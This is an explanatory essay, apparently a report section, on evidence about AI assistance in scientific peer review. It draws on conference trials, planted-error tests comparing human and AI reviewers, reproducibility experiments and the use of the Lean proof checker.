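In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before publication. Machine learning conferences publish full papers, as journals do in other fields. They have become the main place to test AI assistance with reviewing because the number of submissions is growing rapidly.

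In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at one of these conferences, ICLR 2025. They selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for AI feedback, which arrived an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. The feedback, which reviewers could ignore, addressed vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks.

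Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Two researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not significant.

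The trial supports the prediction that reviewers will work on what the AI mentions, although they adopted fewer than one in five of its suggestions. It can't show whether AI causes reviewers to miss flaws, because Thakkar and colleagues designed the tool to sharpen criticisms reviewers had already made, not to suggest new ones.

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a trial of rules on AI use at ICML 2026. They started with 16,877 papers whose authors accepted reviewers with limited AI help, and randomly moved 1,686 of them to reviewers who had to work without AI. The rest could go to reviewers who were allowed to use AI to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the work.

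| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The margin of error for the difference in acceptance is about two percentage points either way, so the policy probably did not have a large effect. But the rules did not fully separate the two groups' use of AI. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and some papers in the other group had reviewers who were under the ban. Neither policy allowed reviewers to ask AI for a paper's weaknesses, so the trial provides little evidence about AI as a second opinion on quality.

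*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review at the AAAI-26 conference received a clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper and contained no scores or recommendations.

Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But respondents thought the AI was more likely than human reviewers to exaggerate minor issues and make technical errors.

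Among reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. These figures come from about 1,400 responses at a conference with more than 28,000 committee members, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also couldn't report flaws that both they and the AI had missed.

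### Tests with planted errors

To count missed flaws, researchers need papers whose flaws they already know. One method is to plant errors in real papers, much as radiology researchers build test sets from known cancers.

Human reviewers have missed most of the errors planted in papers to test them. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal BMJ. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found about three of the nine. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. Kim and colleagues cite a test at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

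AI systems now find most planted errors. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on 783 errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 systems (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested 12 systems (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026).

| Reviewer | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
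| People | Medicine | about 30% |
| AAAI system | AI research | 64% |
| Best of 11 AI systems | Psychology | 71% |
| Best of 12 AI systems | Astrophysics | 71% |
| Best of 11 AI systems | Machine learning | 81% |

The human and AI figures aren't directly comparable, because the papers and errors were different. The BMJ reviewers were also writing ordinary reviews, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Some of the errors given to the AI systems were trivial, such as typos. Still, the gap is wide enough that a good AI system would probably notice many errors that a typical reviewer misses.

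Detection rates vary widely between systems. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two smaller models adapted for reviewing found less than 3%.

Misrepresented sources were hard to catch. On the astrophysics papers, a system that always retrieved and read the cited papers found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Lawyers face the same problem when an AI wrongly describes a real case.

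#### How many comments does a reviewer have to check?

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on unaltered papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. AI models made many of the judgements about what counted as a false positive, and the researchers counted only clear, objective claims of error. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the systems make vague or debatable comments, which also take up a reviewer's time.

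Litvak's results give an idea of the burden. His best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 of the 100 planted errors, or about one for every seven comments. But he had planted ten errors in each paper. If each paper had only one, and the system still found 71% of them and made its other 44 or so comments per paper, only about one comment in 63 would point to one of these errors. Litvak did not check the other comments, so many of them might be correct.

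That is far better than one correct CAD prompt in 445, but checking a comment on a paper takes much longer than looking at a marked spot. Checking 63 comments at five minutes each would take more than five hours. It would help if the AI ranked its comments by importance, although respondents to the AAAI survey complained that the AI was poor at judging importance.

#### Missing information

All of Litvak's systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and he had made each of the seven by removing information from a paper. For one of them, he deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer should ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

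A reviewer who relies on AI comments would get no warning about these omissions. In this they resemble the missing precedents in legal research.

No completed trial appears to have measured whether people find more planted errors with AI than without it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that would come closer to measuring this. Fifty students will write a review and then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers will count major issues found, false concerns and changes for the worse.

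Giving both groups extra time fixes one weakness of the sequential CAD studies, which could not separate the effect of prompts from the effect of a second look. But the trial won't measure whether expecting AI feedback makes students write less careful first reviews, because both groups will write those reviews under the same conditions.

### Checking published results

The best evidence on people working with AI comes from social science. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published results and find errors in the original computer code. The organisers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, use ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT work with minimal guidance.

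Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced 91%, and teams led by ChatGPT reproduced 37%. Teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted teams. An earlier working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reports a difference of 0.7 errors per team.

This is what the radiology record predicts, but reliance on ChatGPT is only one possible explanation. The assisted teams may have lost time writing instructions and reading answers. The researchers also compared the teams on several outcomes, which makes a chance difference on one of them more likely. Newer models are much better at reading and running code, so a repeat of the experiment could turn out differently.

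Scientists have already seen some of that improvement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in the papers' code, which human reviewers often lack the time to read.

AI checkers can also flag a correct result as wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project that used AI to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. Some authors confirmed errors and corrected their papers, but in one case the organisers had to withdraw a claim that a result was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

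Showing the output to authors is a good safeguard against such false alarms, because authors have a strong reason to challenge them. They have much less reason to point out a flaw that the AI missed, so showing them the output doesn't guard against misses.

Some checkers require little judgement because they look only for errors that anyone can verify. Statcheck, a program for psychology papers, recalculates p-values from the test statistics and degrees of freedom reported with them. If a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.01, the program flags it because the correct value is about 0.04. A reader can confirm this in a minute, but the calculation can't reveal a badly designed experiment.

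AI models can extend this approach to other kinds of error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a GPT-5 checker to look only for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers, such as faulty mathematics, contradictions and miscalculations. The checker suggested corrections only when they were clearly safe.

Limiting AI to checkable errors fits what it does best. James Zou, who worked on the ICLR trial, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that AI is strongest on checkable inconsistencies and weaker on novelty and significance. The AAAI system showed the same pattern, finding 76% of planted correctness errors but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. In some cases, an early stage detected a significance error but the final review omitted it.

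### When reviewers share blind spots

AI systems miss some of the same errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 missed 29% of the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 58%. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed the same error about 7% of the time (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58). Even with all 11 systems combined, 7% of the errors were missed. Using more than one system still helped, since combining all 11 raised the share of errors found from 71% for GPT-5.5 alone to 93%.

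The same problem can affect human reviewers who consult similar AI systems. A journal normally asks two or three people to review a paper because each may notice something different. *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that when reviewers privately use similar AI models, their errors become correlated. An editor might then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The survey at ICML suggests that banning AI use won't prevent this.

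There is some evidence that AI makes reviews more alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Fully AI-generated reviews averaged 0.486 on a measure of similarity between reviews of different papers, and the rest averaged 0.467. The difference is small, and similar wording doesn't prove that reviews miss the same flaws.

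Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, proposes giving an AI report to only one of two reviewers. In his theoretical model, this can combine the benefit of AI with one independent human reading. He also points out that a report that arrives after the reviews can still influence them. If reviewers know which issues the AI will check, they may put their effort elsewhere. That would be sensible if the AI checked those issues well, but if it didn't, errors there would be more likely to be missed.

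Blind spots are a greater concern when AI reviews work that AI has written. Language models tend to rate their own output above other text that people judge equally good. An AI's approval of its own paper is therefore weak evidence of quality, although this bias doesn't show that the AI misses specific errors. A model from another company is probably a better reviewer, given how much Litvak gained by combining systems.

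### What a proof checker can and can't guarantee

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reviewer's attention. A long proof may contain thousands of steps, and one invalid step can ruin it. A reviewer checking them has much the same task as a radiologist looking for a rare cancer, and she may skim a step because it looks routine or because she trusts the author.

A proof checker such as Lean does this part of the work by fixed rules. A person or an AI writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, accepted axioms and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. It checks the last step as strictly as the first, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

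A check by Lean is very different from a second opinion that a reader has to weigh against her own, because once Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to search it for invalid steps. Lean's core program could in principle contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and that scrutiny benefits every proof checked with it.

People still have to check that the formal theorem means what the author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The formal statement should say that for every number N, there is such a pair above N. If the author writes "for some number N" by mistake, the statement is trivial, because 3 and 5 are a pair above 1. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

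The definitions need the same care, because an error in one can change the meaning of every statement that uses it. Readers should also check the list of assumptions behind the proof, which Lean can print, in case the author has assumed something that needed proving. This may still take an expert hours, but she has to read only a few pages of definitions and statements instead of a proof that might run to hundreds of pages.

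The method doesn't extend to most of science. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but it can't check whether a laboratory measured something correctly or left out patients who did badly.

A valid proof does not show that its author understands it. Partly for this reason, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules. For 2026, STOC offered authors an optional automated review of their papers. For 2027, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

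A video gives reviewers some evidence, beyond the paper itself, that the author understands her work. It is weaker evidence than her answers to live questions, because she could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote for her.
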